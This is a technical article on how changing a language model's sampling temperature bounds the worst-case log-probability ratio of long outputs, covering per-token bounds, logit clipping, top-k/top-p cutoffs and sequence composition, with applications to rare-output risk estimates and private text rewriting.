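# Temperature scaling and worst-case log-probability ratios over long generated sequences

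## What is compared: the same model at two temperatures

Sampling temperature, T, is a positive number that sets how random a language model's output is. Changing T alters the model's probabilities at every step of generation, so it can multiply the probability of a long text by a very large factor. The worst-case log-probability ratio is the logarithm of the largest such factor for any output. It matters when someone has estimated how often some kind of output occurs at one temperature and wants to know what the estimate implies at another.

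### From logits to sequences

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a context c (the prompt and whatever text already follows it), the model computes one real number for each token v in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, z_v. They can be negative and they need not sum to anything in particular, so a function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

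p(v | c) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to all of them multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike.

Generation is a loop. A sampler draws one token from p(· | c), appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer context, until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

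P(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

An output of three tokens with conditional probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. The prompt stays fixed, and the notation leaves it out. Models that generate tokens left to right in this way are called autoregressive. *Temperature Scaling in Discrete Sequence (Language) Models* (Scheufele, Blohm and Garg, 2026) covers both these and diffusion language models, which fill in tokens in varying orders and have sequence probabilities that are much harder to compute.

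### Dividing the logits by T

Temperature enters between the logits and the softmax. The sampler first divides every logit by T:

p_T(v | c) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Sampling at T = 1 gives the base distribution, written p for one token and P for a whole sequence. Any other T gives a tempered distribution, written p_T for one token and P_T for a sequence in which the sampler tempers every token.

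The same operation works on probabilities directly. Write Z for the sum in the softmax at T = 1. Then z_v = ln p(v) + ln Z, and so exp(z_v / T) = p(v)^(1/T) · Z^(1/T). The factor Z^(1/T) is the same for every token and cancels, which leaves

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

Dividing logits by T is equivalent to raising probabilities to the power 1/T and renormalising. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves this and notes that some papers define temperature using logits and others using log-probabilities. The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics. If we treat the negative logit as the energy of a state, p_T is the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a system at temperature T.

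The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two tokens u and v:

p_T(u) / p_T(v) = (p(u) / p(v))^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a token nine times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, so it becomes only three times as likely. The ranking of the tokens is the same at every temperature. As T grows without limit, p_T approaches the uniform distribution. As T approaches 0, all the probability mass moves to the top token (the most probable one in the context), if there is no tie.

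Which tokens gain when T rises a little? Differentiating ln p_T(v) with respect to T gives

d ln p_T(v) / dT = (m_T − z_v) / T²

where m_T is the average logit under p_T. A token gains exactly when its logit lies below that average. The average weights tokens by their probability, so where the model is confident it sits close to the logit of the top token, and nearly the whole vocabulary lies beneath it. Raising T then takes mass from one or a few likely tokens and spreads it over a great many rare ones. In proportion to its size, the rarest token grows fastest.

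P_T here always means the distribution produced by tempering each token separately. This differs from raising the probability of each whole sequence to the power 1/T and renormalising. Scheufele and colleagues describe the whole-sequence method as intractable because the normalising sum runs over every possible sequence.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that the entropy of a single distribution, the average of minus the log-probability, never falls as T rises, but they give a counterexample for sequences under this P_T. It has two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token's probabilities are 51% and 49%. After the likelier choice, the second token's probabilities are again 51% and 49%, while after the other choice they are 99% and 1%. Lowering T shifts probability toward the branch where the second token is still uncertain. Their probabilities give an entropy for the pair that rises from about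 1.058 to 1.077 nats as T falls from 1/3 to 1/10. The example is artificial, and Mattei and Loureiro leave its relevance to real language models open, but it is a reason to be careful with the common description of temperature as a control on diversity.

### Why users change the temperature

People lower the temperature when they want the model's best guess. Scheufele and colleagues describe the working assumption that likelihood under the model correlates with quality, so shifting probability towards likely outputs improves the average output. People raise the temperature when they want variety, which helps when they can draw several answers and keep a good one. A common measure here is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability u, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − u)^k.

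The best temperature tends to rise with k, the number of samples. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, recounts that the paper introducing Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing code, reported that one model did best at a temperature near 0.2 for pass@1 and near 0.8 for pass@100. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found a similar rise in three variants of Mistral-7B, although the best temperature range moved only slowly beyond 32 samples.

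Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, prove a conditional version of this pattern. They look for the sampling distribution that maximises pass@k while keeping its entropy above a floor and its cross-entropy against the base model (the average negative base log-probability) below a ceiling. If the floor rises with k by a rule they specify, the optimal temperature does not fall as k grows, at least in what they call the high-coverage regime. If the floor is fixed, the solution does not depend on k, because pass@k increases whenever u does.

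Jeong likewise notes that, for a single task, the temperature that maximises u also maximises pass@k for every k. The best temperature for a benchmark can therefore change with k only if its tasks respond differently to temperature. As k grows, easy tasks get solved anyway, so the score depends increasingly on the hard ones. If hard tasks gain proportionally more from a higher temperature, and each pass@k curve has a single peak, the best temperature cannot fall as k grows. In one of Jeong's worked cases, with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it rises from 0 at k = 1 to about 0.54 at k = 5 and 0.67 at k = 10. In another mix, it starts at 1 and falls towards 5/12. Both cases are algebraic and involve no language model, but the second is enough to refute any unconditional rule that the best temperature rises with k.

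Measurements on real models fit a loose version of the link. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on three benchmarks, covering code, mathematics and story characters' beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. For nearly every question, the chance of success had a single peak, either at T = 0 or at a positive temperature. The best mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but much of that advantage disappeared when they retuned the single temperature for each k.

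A sensible temperature depends on the task and on how many answers the user plans to sample, so an evaluator who studies a model at T = 1 cannot assume that users will run it at that temperature.

### Measuring the change

The basic quantity is the log-ratio of an output x, the natural logarithm of its tempered probability divided by its base probability:

ln (P_T(x) / P(x))

The log-ratio is positive if the change of temperature makes x more likely and negative if it makes x less likely. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. One nat is a factor of e, about 2.72, and a factor of ten is about 2.3 nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Logarithms are useful here because a sequence's probability is a product over its tokens, so its log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios.

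A vocabulary of three tokens, with base probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, shows the behaviour at two temperatures:

| Base probability | Probability at T = 0.5 | Log-ratio (nats) | Probability at T = 2 | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.990 | +0.10 | 0.703 | −0.25 |
| 0.09 | 0.0099 | −2.21 | 0.222 | +0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.00012 | −4.40 | 0.074 | +2.00 |

There are two natural ways to condense a column of log-ratios into one number. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) takes the average, weighted by the distribution that stands first in the notation:

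D(P_T‖P) = Σ_x P_T(x) · ln (P_T(x) / P(x))

The max-divergence takes the largest value:

D_∞(P_T‖P) = max_x ln (P_T(x) / P(x))

In the example at T = 2, the KL divergence of the tempered distribution from the base distribution is about 0.18 nats, and the max-divergence is 2.00. The KL divergence is the average log-probability ratio under the tempered distribution and the max-divergence is the maximum, so the KL divergence is never larger. Both are Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order from 0 to infinity, with the KL divergence at order 1 and the max-divergence at order infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the divergence never decreases as the order increases.

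The maximum log-ratio can be far larger than the average when some outputs are rare. Suppose an output has probability one in a billion under P and one in a thousand under another distribution Q, while all other outputs keep their relative proportions. Its probability is a million times higher under Q, a log-ratio of 13.8 nats. Yet D(Q‖P) is only about 0.013 nats, because the output is still rare under Q and has little weight in the average. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out a large increase in the probability of a rare event, so the worst case needs separate treatment.

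Van Erven and Harremoës also interpret the max-divergence in terms of data compression, where D_∞(P‖Q) is the "worst-case regret" of coding with Q rather than with P. An ideal code for Q uses −ln Q(x) nats to encode the output x, and an ideal code for P uses −ln P(x). The difference is the log-ratio ln (P(x) / Q(x)), and its maximum over x is the largest number of extra nats that coding with Q can require on any single output. If a code designed for the model at T = 1 is used on outputs from the model at temperature T, it requires at most D_∞(P_T‖P) extra nats on any output.

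The order of the two distributions matters. By definition of the maximum, every output x satisfies

P_T(x) ≤ exp(D_∞(P_T‖P)) · P(x)

and, with the roles exchanged,

P_T(x) ≥ exp(−D_∞(P‖P_T)) · P(x)

D_∞(P_T‖P) limits how much the change of temperature can amplify an output, and D_∞(P‖P_T) limits how much it can suppress one. The two divergences can differ widely. In the table, warming to T = 2 amplifies the rarest token by a factor of 7.4 but suppresses the top token by a factor of only 1.28. Cooling to T = 0.5 amplifies no token by more than a factor of 1.10, because the top token already had 90% of the mass, but it suppresses the rarest token by a factor of 82. Swapping the arguments still gives a valid divergence, but it bounds suppression instead of amplification, or the reverse. Van Erven and Harremoës note that only the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 is symmetric in its two arguments.

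### From one output to a set of outputs

Few people care about the probability of one exact string. They care about a kind of output, such as all answers that contain a working exploit, and that is a set S with perhaps an astronomical number of members. The bound for single outputs carries over to S without any loss. Write D for D_∞(P_T‖P). Then

P_T(S) = Σ_{x∈S} P_T(x) ≤ Σ_{x∈S} exp(D) · P(x) = exp(D) · P(S)

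The first step adds up the probabilities of the members of S, the middle step applies the bound to each member, and the last takes the constant factor out of the sum. Hence, for any set S of outputs,

P_T(S) ≤ exp(D_∞(P_T‖P)) · P(S)

The same argument with the other divergence gives a floor, P_T(S) ≥ exp(−D_∞(P‖P_T)) · P(S).

The proof holds for any set S, whatever its size and whether or not anyone can list its members. It also covers cases where membership in S is a matter of probability. Suppose a grader, human or automatic, flags output x with probability f(x) and applies the same standard at both temperatures. Multiplying each term of the sum by f(x) doesn't affect the argument, so the overall flag rate satisfies the same inequality.

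No proof can give a smaller factor that holds for every set S. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the max-divergence equals the logarithm of the largest ratio P_T(S) / P(S) over all sets, and the set containing only the most amplified output reaches that maximum. A tighter bound requires some knowledge of S, for instance that it excludes the outputs whose probabilities the temperature change increases by the largest factors.

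Someone has estimated P(S), the probability of an unwanted kind of output at T = 1, and wants to know how large P_T(S) could be at the temperature where the model will run. Suppose the estimate is one in a million and is exact. If D_∞(P_T‖P) is 3 nats, P_T(S) is at most about 20 times P(S), or 20 in a million. If it is 14 nats, the factor is about 1.2 million, which puts the upper limit above 1 and makes the bound vacuous. For a real model, D_∞(P_T‖P) can grow in proportion to the length of the output.

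## Bounding the ratio for a single token

A sequence's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so to bound it for a long output, we first bound the log-ratio at one position. For a fixed context, we write p_i for the base probability of token i, where i runs from 1 to the vocabulary size V. Every p_i is positive because the softmax exponentiates finite logits.

### The exact log-ratio

Take the formula p_T(i) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T), divide both sides by p_i and take logarithms:

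ln (p_T(i) / p_i) = (1/T − 1) ln p_i − ln Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

The sum over the vocabulary is the same for every token, so the log-ratio differs between tokens only in its first term, a fixed multiple of ln p_i. When T is below 1, the multiplier is positive and the log-ratio rises with p_i, so the most likely token gains most and the least likely token loses most. When T is above 1, the multiplier is negative and the order reverses. The worst case is therefore always at either the most or the least likely token, and computing it requires only the sum and that token's probability.

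A vocabulary of three tokens with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 shows both patterns. Each cell in the first three rows gives the tempered probability, with the log-ratio in brackets:

| Base probability | T = 0.5 | T = 0.9 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.783 (+0.2657) | 0.625 (+0.0411) | 0.473 (−0.2384) |
| 0.3 | 0.196 (−0.4274) | 0.289 (−0.0359) | 0.334 (+0.1082) |
| 0.1 | 0.022 (−1.5261) | 0.085 (−0.1580) | 0.193 (+0.6575) |
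| D_∞(p_T‖p) | 0.2657 | 0.0411 | 0.6575 |
| D_∞(p‖p_T) | 1.5261 | 0.1580 | 0.2384 |
| Sum of the two | 1.7918 | 0.1991 | 0.8959 |

At T = 0.5, for instance, the squared probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46. The top token's new probability is 0.36/0.46, or 0.783. This is 1.304 times its old probability, so the log ratio is 0.2657.

The formula has a second form that makes the bounds easier to see. The Rényi entropy of order α is

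H_α(p) = (1 / (1 − α)) · ln Σ_j p_j^α

It approaches the ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. As α grows without limit it approaches the min-entropy, H_∞(p), which is the surprisal of the top token. With α = 1/T, the second term of the log-ratio, −ln Σ_j p_j^(1/T), equals (1/T − 1) · H_{1/T}(p). Write s_i = −ln p_i for the surprisal of token i, and the whole expression becomes

ln (p_T(i) / p_i) = (1/T − 1) · (H_{1/T}(p) − s_i)

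The Rényi entropy of order 1/T is thus the break-even surprisal, at which changing the temperature from 1 to T leaves a token's probability unchanged. Cooling raises the probability of every token with a surprisal below this value, and warming raises the probability of every token with a surprisal above it. In the example at T = 2, the break-even surprisal is 0.988 nats. The middle token has a surprisal of 1.204 nats, so its probability rises, as does that of the rarest token.

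### The two directions add up to |1/T − 1| R

D_∞(p_T‖p) is the largest log-ratio at the position, and D_∞(p‖p_T) is minus the smallest. Adding the two gives the largest log-ratio minus the smallest. The sum over the vocabulary cancels in that subtraction, and what remains is |1/T − 1| times the difference between the logarithms of the largest and smallest probabilities. That difference is the logit range, R. Hence, exactly and for every T,

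D_∞(p_T‖p) + D_∞(p‖p_T) = |1/T − 1| · R

In the example, R is ln 6, or 1.7918, and multiplying it by 1, 1/9 and 1/2 for the three temperatures gives the last row of the table. Neither divergence can be negative, because two distributions cannot both sum to 1 if one is below the other at every token. Each divergence is therefore also at most |1/T − 1| R.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for arbitrary changes of logits. Their problem is a different one: the same weights give slightly different logits when different software or number formats run them. Lemma 1 of the paper compares the softmax of z with the softmax of z + ε, where ε is any vector of logit differences, and writes span(ε) for the largest entry of ε minus the smallest. At temperature 1 the lemma has three parts:

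- The ratio of a token's two probabilities lies between exp(−span(ε)) and exp(span(ε)).
- The KL divergence is at most span(ε)²/8.
- The total-variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is at most tanh(span(ε)/4).

The lemma applies to temperature with ε = (1/T − 1) z. Then z + ε = z/T, so the second softmax is the tempered distribution, and span(ε) = |1/T − 1| R. The lemma's ratio bound therefore becomes the bound given above for each direction.

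The sum identity is sharper than Lemma 1 and holds for any ε, not only one produced by a temperature change. The log-ratio of token v is ε_v minus a constant that all tokens share, so the two max-divergences add up to exactly span(ε). Lemma 1 allows a ratio as large as exp(span(ε)) in either direction, but the identity shows that, for a given span, a larger max-divergence in one direction makes the other smaller by the same amount. When only the temperature changes, ε is a multiple of the logits, so its extreme entries belong to the most likely and least likely tokens.

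The other two parts of the lemma suit small perturbations. Wu and Xu show that a two-token distribution attains the tanh bound, but the two tokens in their example swap ranks, which a temperature change cannot cause. The KL bound grows with the square of the span. Once the span passes 8 nats, it is weaker than the elementary bound that KL divergence cannot exceed max-divergence. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Wu and Xu checked the KL and total-variation bounds for 14 pairs of software configurations on 500 prompts each and found no violation. The total-variation bound was loose, with the measured distance averaging about 7% of what the bound allows given the largest logit change. Most of the probability sat on a few tokens, while the bound depends on the largest logit change among all 152,064 tokens.

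Their perturbations were also far smaller than those temperature produces. Switching from 32-bit arithmetic to the 16-bit format BF16 moved the most affected logit by about 0.26 on average, so the span was roughly half a nat at most. Lowering T from 1 to 0.9 at a position with a logit range of 27 nats produces a span of 3 nats.

### Cooling: a bound from the vocabulary size

A bound in terms of R requires access to the logits. When T is below 1, another bound requires only the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

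The worst case under cooling is the top token, whose surprisal is the min-entropy, so the exact value is

D_∞(p_T‖p) = (1/T − 1) · (H_{1/T}(p) − H_∞(p))

Since a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, Σ_j p_j^(1/T) ≥ p_max^(1/T). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns this into (1/T − 1) · H_{1/T}(p) ≤ (1/T) · H_∞(p), or, after multiplying by T,

H_∞(p) ≥ (1 − T) · H_{1/T}(p)

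Putting this lower limit for the min-entropy into the exact value leaves (1/T − 1) · T · H_{1/T}(p), and therefore

D_∞(p_T‖p) ≤ (1 − T) · H_{1/T}(p)

It remains to limit the entropy. The function x^(1/T) is convex when T is below 1, so the average of p_j^(1/T) over the vocabulary is at least the average probability, 1/V, raised to the power 1/T. The sum is then at least V^(1 − 1/T), which gives H_{1/T}(p) ≤ ln V and

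D_∞(p_T‖p) ≤ (1 − T) · ln V

Cooling can multiply a token's probability by at most V^(1−T) for any model and context, where V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, ln V is 11.76, so the limit is 1.2 nats (a factor of about 3) at T = 0.9, 3.5 nats (about 34) at T = 0.7 and 5.9 nats (about 360) at T = 0.5. The limit changes little with vocabulary size. For the 152,064 tokens of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it is 3.6 nats at T = 0.7.

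The bound (1 − T) · H_{1/T}(p) exceeds the true value by exactly (1 − T) times the surprisal of the top token under the tempered distribution. In the three-token example at T = 0.5, the entropy of order 2 is 0.7765 nats, so the bound is 0.3883. The true value is 0.2657, and the difference of 0.1226 is half of −ln 0.783, where 0.783 is the top token's tempered probability.

The final step to ln V looks more wasteful, since few contexts leave a model close to indifferent among its whole vocabulary. Even so, nobody can improve much on (1 − T) ln V without knowing more than V and T. Give the top token probability x and let the other V − 1 tokens share the rest equally, with

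x = ((1 − T)/T)^T · (V − 1)^(−(1−T))

For any vocabulary of three or more tokens, the top token's log-ratio is then at least

(1 − T) ln(V − 1) + T ln T + (1 − T) ln(1 − T)

The last two terms together never fall below −ln 2, so the worst distribution comes within about 0.7 nats of the bound. At T = 0.7 and V = 128,000, this construction gives the top token a base probability of 1.6%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises that probability to about 30%, so the log-ratio is 2.93 nats, compared with a bound of 3.53.

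That distribution has a leading token with low probability and a very large, flat tail. Distributions in real contexts often look quite different. In the exact formula, the two entropies coincide when the distribution is uniform, so cooling changes nothing. When the model is confident, cooling can raise the top token's probability only slightly. The token's log-ratio cannot exceed its surprisal, because no probability exceeds 1, and it approaches that limit as T goes to 0. A top token at 99% can gain at most about 0.01 nats at any temperature.

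For cooling, (1/T − 1) R and (1 − T) ln V are both valid upper limits, and the first is smaller only when the logit range R is below T · ln V. At T = 0.7 with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the two limits are equal at R = 8.2 nats. When R is larger, the limit based on vocabulary size is tighter, and it can be calculated without inspecting the logits.

### Warming: no bound without a floor

Above T = 1, the worst case moves to the least likely token, and vocabulary size no longer limits the ratio. In a two-token vocabulary where the rarer token has probability δ at T = 1, raising the temperature to T = 2 changes that probability to √δ / (√δ + √(1 − δ)). For small δ this is close to √δ, so the ratio of new to old probability is close to 1/√δ. The ratio is about 1,000 when δ is one in a million and about a million when δ is one in a trillion, and it grows without bound as δ approaches zero.

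For a general vocabulary the argument runs through the sum identity. Tempering p_T at temperature 1/T restores p, so suppression under warming is amplification under cooling, viewed from the other end. The cooling bound applies to it and gives D_∞(p‖p_T) ≤ (1 − 1/T) ln V for T above 1. Subtracting this from the identity puts the amplification between two limits:

(1 − 1/T) · (R − ln V) ≤ D_∞(p_T‖p) ≤ (1 − 1/T) · R

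The left side grows with R without end, so no bound in terms of V and T alone can exist. The right side is the bound that holds once R is known. At T = 2, with 128,000 tokens and a logit range of 26.7 nats, the true value lies between 7.5 and 13.4 nats. The four cases are:

| Change | Amplification, D_∞(p_T‖p) | Suppression, D_∞(p‖p_T) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling, T < 1 | At the top token; at most (1 − T) ln V | At the least likely token; at most (1/T − 1) R |
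| Warming, T > 1 | At the least likely token; at most (1 − 1/T) R | At the top token; at most (1 − 1/T) ln V |

Although no single factor bounds the ratio for every token, an unlikely token can remain unlikely after temperature scaling. For T above 1, each p_j^(1/T) is at least p_j, so the normalising sum is at least 1 and p_T(i) ≤ p_i^(1/T) for every token. In the two-token example, setting T = 2 makes the one-in-a-trillion token about a million times more likely, but its probability is still only about one in a million.

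Work on text quality also finds the effect concentrated in the tail. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) observes that grammar and meaning rule out most tokens in most contexts, so the tail tokens that gain probability at higher temperatures are largely unacceptable. Its Theorem 4.2 gives an upper limit on precision, the share of generated text that is plausible in the true language. For an output of one token, the limit is the acceptable fraction of the vocabulary multiplied by exp(R/T), where R is the largest logit difference the model produces in any context. With 100 acceptable tokens out of 128,000 and R at 26.7, this limit drops below 1 only when T exceeds about 3.7, so the theorem is of little use for a single token from such a model at ordinary temperatures.

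A finite factor for warming requires a floor on the smallest probability, either assumed or imposed. Papagiannis and colleagues assume one in their analysis of optimal decoding, which requires every token to have probability at least some ρ > 0 at every step. This floor makes R at most ln(1/ρ), so the factor for warming is at most (1/ρ)^(1 − 1/T), which is 1,000 when ρ is one in a billion and T = 1.5. Any single softmax satisfies the assumption for some ρ, but it is difficult to name a value that holds in every context the model may be given.

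### Clipped logits and published ranges

Researchers working on private text rewriting have had to impose a floor because their guarantees bound max-divergence. Differential privacy requires that changing the private input multiply the probability of any output by at most exp(ε), where the number ε is the privacy budget. In these methods, a language model rewrites a sensitive text and a sampler draws each token at a chosen temperature. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* that raw logits are unbounded in theory, so the budget would have to be infinite without further measures. The standard remedy is clipping, which raises every logit below a lower limit to that limit and lowers every logit above an upper limit to that limit.

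Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024) prove the bound for one token in *DP-MLM*. If clipping confines the logits to an interval of width Δ, changing the input text moves each logit by at most Δ. This changes the numerator of the softmax by a factor of at most exp(Δ/T) and the normalising sum by at most another exp(Δ/T), so the privacy budget per token is 2Δ/T. The constant is different when only the temperature changes and the context is fixed, because both distributions then use the same logits. The range of those logits, R, is at most Δ after clipping, so by the sum identity the worst-case log-ratios in the two directions add up to at most |1/T − 1| Δ.

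Because these papers have to state Δ, they provide values for real models. Meisenbacher and colleagues recorded the logits of RoBERTa-base on 1,000 texts and set the interval from the mean to four standard deviations above it, to preserve the high logits and clamp the low ones. Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024), in *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, used the same rule for Google's FLAN-T5-base and obtained −19.23 to 7.48, a width of 26.71. *DP-GTR* (2025) describes a measurement on 1,000 questions and lists privacy budgets for four models; halving each model's budget at T = 1 gives its width. Li and colleagues set limits of 5 and 20 for their rewriter, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

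The table gives the resulting bound on amplification, (1 − 1/T) times the width, with the corresponding factor in brackets:

| Model | Source | Width (nats) | Bound at T = 1.2 | Bound at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | *DP-GTR* | 9.7 | 1.6 (5) | 4.9 (130) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Li and colleagues | 15 | 2.5 (12) | 7.5 (1,800) |
| RoBERTa | *DP-GTR* | 19.5 | 3.3 (26) | 9.8 (17,000) |
| FLAN-T5-base | Meisenbacher and Matthes | 26.7 | 4.5 (86) | 13.4 (630,000) |
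| GPT-2 | *DP-GTR* | 88 | 14.7 (2.3 million) | 44 (about 10^19) |

The T5 budgets in *DP-GTR* imply the same width that Meisenbacher and Matthes report, 26.71, so the two papers probably use the same measurement.

None of these widths is a measured value of R. An interval that starts at the mean excludes the lower part of the distribution, which contains the least likely token, so the range at a position before clipping can be much wider. The widths can also be too large, because the mean and standard deviation pool logits from many positions. If the average logit shifts from one context to the next, that shift adds to the pooled spread but doesn't affect the softmax. This may partly explain GPT-2's very wide interval.

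*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) handles the offset by re-centring each logit vector when clipping it to the range from −c to c. Without re-centring, c has to be twice as large to avoid distorting the sampling.

Clipping supports a bound only if the logits are clipped at both temperatures. Suppose someone estimates a rare token's probability from unclipped logits at T = 1, but the deployed system clips the logits and then raises the temperature. If the token's logit was 40 nats below the lower limit, clipping alone raises it by 40 nats relative to every token inside the interval. The bound still holds between the clipped model's distributions at the two temperatures, but the estimate came from the unclipped distribution.

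Clipping also changes the text. Meisenbacher and Matthes rewrote blog posts with and without clipping at matched temperatures. At a budget of 25, which corresponds to T of about 2.1, the clipped output had roughly half the perplexity of the unclipped output (8,770 against 16,926, measured with GPT-2) and stayed closer in meaning to the original. At a budget of 50, or T of about 1.07, the perplexities were 1,234 with clipping and 1,380 without, and the two settings preserved meaning about equally well. The improvement is odd because clipping can only move the odds between two tokens towards even, which should make text noisier. Meisenbacher and Matthes credit clipping with the improvement but don't offer a mechanism. It is easier to accept their finding that clipping mattered much more at high temperature than near T = 1, since the tail carries more of the probability at high temperature.

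A model's operator can clip its logits, but outside users often cannot see them. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (2023) ran its main comparison without clipping because ChatGPT did not expose its logits. An evaluator who cannot see or clip the logits but knows the vocabulary size V can still use the (1 − T) ln V bound for cooling, but has no finite bound for warming.

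### Top-k and top-p cutoffs

Many samplers discard the tail. A top-k cutoff keeps the k most probable tokens, and a top-p cutoff keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold θ. The sampler then divides the surviving probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Call the kept group A and its total base probability p(A), and suppose the sampler makes the cut first and applies the temperature afterwards. Renormalising the cut distribution multiplies each surviving base probability by 1/p(A). Tempering then acts on a smaller vocabulary, whose logit range R_A runs only from the top token to the least likely survivor. Compared with the full base distribution p, the final distribution q satisfies, for T above 1,

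D_∞(q‖p) ≤ (1 − 1/T) · R_A + ln (1/p(A))

For T below 1, the first term becomes (1 − T) ln |A|, where |A| is the number of surviving tokens. With 50 surviving tokens at T = 0.7, that term is 1.2 nats, compared with 3.5 nats for the full vocabulary.

Unlike a top-k cutoff, a top-p cutoff gives a bound on R_A that holds in every context. Top-k limits only the number of surviving tokens, so where the model is nearly certain, the k-th token can still be extremely unlikely. Under top-p, the tokens already kept when the sampler adds the last survivor have a total probability below θ, so more than 1 − θ remains for at most V others. The last survivor is the most probable of those others, so its probability exceeds (1 − θ)/V. Hence R_A is less than ln(V/(1 − θ)), which is 14.1 nats for θ = 0.9 and V = 128,000. The renormalising term adds at most ln(1/θ), or 0.1 nats. At T = 2 the total bound for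 warming is about 7.1 nats, and calculating it requires no access to the logits.

The bound depends on whether the sampler applies the temperature or the cutoff first. If the temperature comes first, the floor holds for the tempered probabilities. Base log-probabilities are spread T times as widely as tempered ones, so R_A can be T times as large, and the bound becomes (T − 1) ln(V/(1 − θ)) + ln(1/θ). At T = 2 that is 14.2 nats, twice as much as before. A cutoff relative to the top token's probability would control R_A more directly. For example, keeping only tokens at least 1% as likely as the top token makes R_A at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

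In the three-token example at T = 2, keeping only the two most likely tokens changes their probabilities to 0.586 and 0.414. The largest log-ratio against the original distribution falls from 0.6575 to 0.3226. Renormalising limits this reduction by raising the middle token's log-ratio from 0.1082 to 0.3226. Removing the third token also makes D_∞(p‖q) infinite, because that token's base probability is 0.1 and its new probability is zero. Clipping avoids this by raising low logits to a floor, which leaves every token possible.

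When the reverse divergence is infinite, tests run with a cutoff put no multiplicative bound on how likely a behaviour is without the cutoff. For example, an evaluator who samples with θ = 0.9 and never sees a certain token cannot conclude that it is rare in the base distribution, because the discarded tokens may together hold up to 10% of the probability there.

Applying the same top-p threshold at both temperatures does not always fix this. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, so a sampler that applies the cutoff after temperature scaling may keep more tokens at the higher temperature. With θ = 0.85, the sampler in the example keeps two tokens at T = 1, where they hold 0.9 of the probability, and all three at T = 2, where the first two hold only 0.807. The third token's probability rises from zero to 0.193, so the amplification is infinite. A top-k cutoff avoids this problem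 because temperature preserves the ranking, so the same k tokens survive at every T.

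## Adding the bounds over a sequence

An output's probability is a product over its tokens at both temperatures, so its log-ratio is a sum:

ln (P_T(x) / P(x)) = Σ_t ln (p_T(x_t | c_t) / p(x_t | c_t))

Here c_t is the context at step t, consisting of the prompt and the tokens x_1 to x_{t−1}. The tokens need not be independent. Each term compares the base and tempered distributions in the same context c_t, so the per-token formulas apply to it.

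Putting the break-even form of the log-ratio into each term gives

ln (P_T(x) / P(x)) = (1/T − 1) · (Σ_t H_{1/T}(c_t) − S(x))

where H_{1/T}(c_t) is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T of the next-token distribution in context c_t, and S(x) = −ln P(x) is the surprisal of the whole output. Cooling raises an output's probability when its surprisal is below the total of the entropies along its path. That total varies from path to path, so two outputs with the same base probability can have different log-ratios. Under cooling, the one that passes through more uncertain contexts gains more. This would not happen if the sampler raised whole-sequence probabilities to the power 1/T, because the normalising sum would then be the same for every output and the log-ratio would depend on P(x) alone.

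### Average contexts and worst contexts

For the KL divergence, the sum over tokens leads to an exact rule, the chain rule:

D(P_T‖P) = Σ_t E[ D(p_T(· | c_t) ‖ p(· | c_t)) ]

The expectation E averages over the contexts that tempered sampling produces, so a context that the sampler reaches once in a million runs has a weight of one in a million, however much the temperature changes the distribution there.

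The max-divergence has no such equality. For an output of two tokens, it satisfies

D_∞(first token) + min_c D_∞(second token | c) ≤ D_∞(P_T‖P) ≤ D_∞(first token) + max_c D_∞(second token | c)

where c ranges over the possible first tokens. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), a paper that restates privacy guarantees in terms of Rényi divergences, gives this rule for every order from 1 to infinity. Altschuler and Chewi (2024), in *Shifted Composition III*, point to the same contrast in their work on random sampling algorithms: the KL rule has an average over contexts where the general Rényi rule has a supremum.

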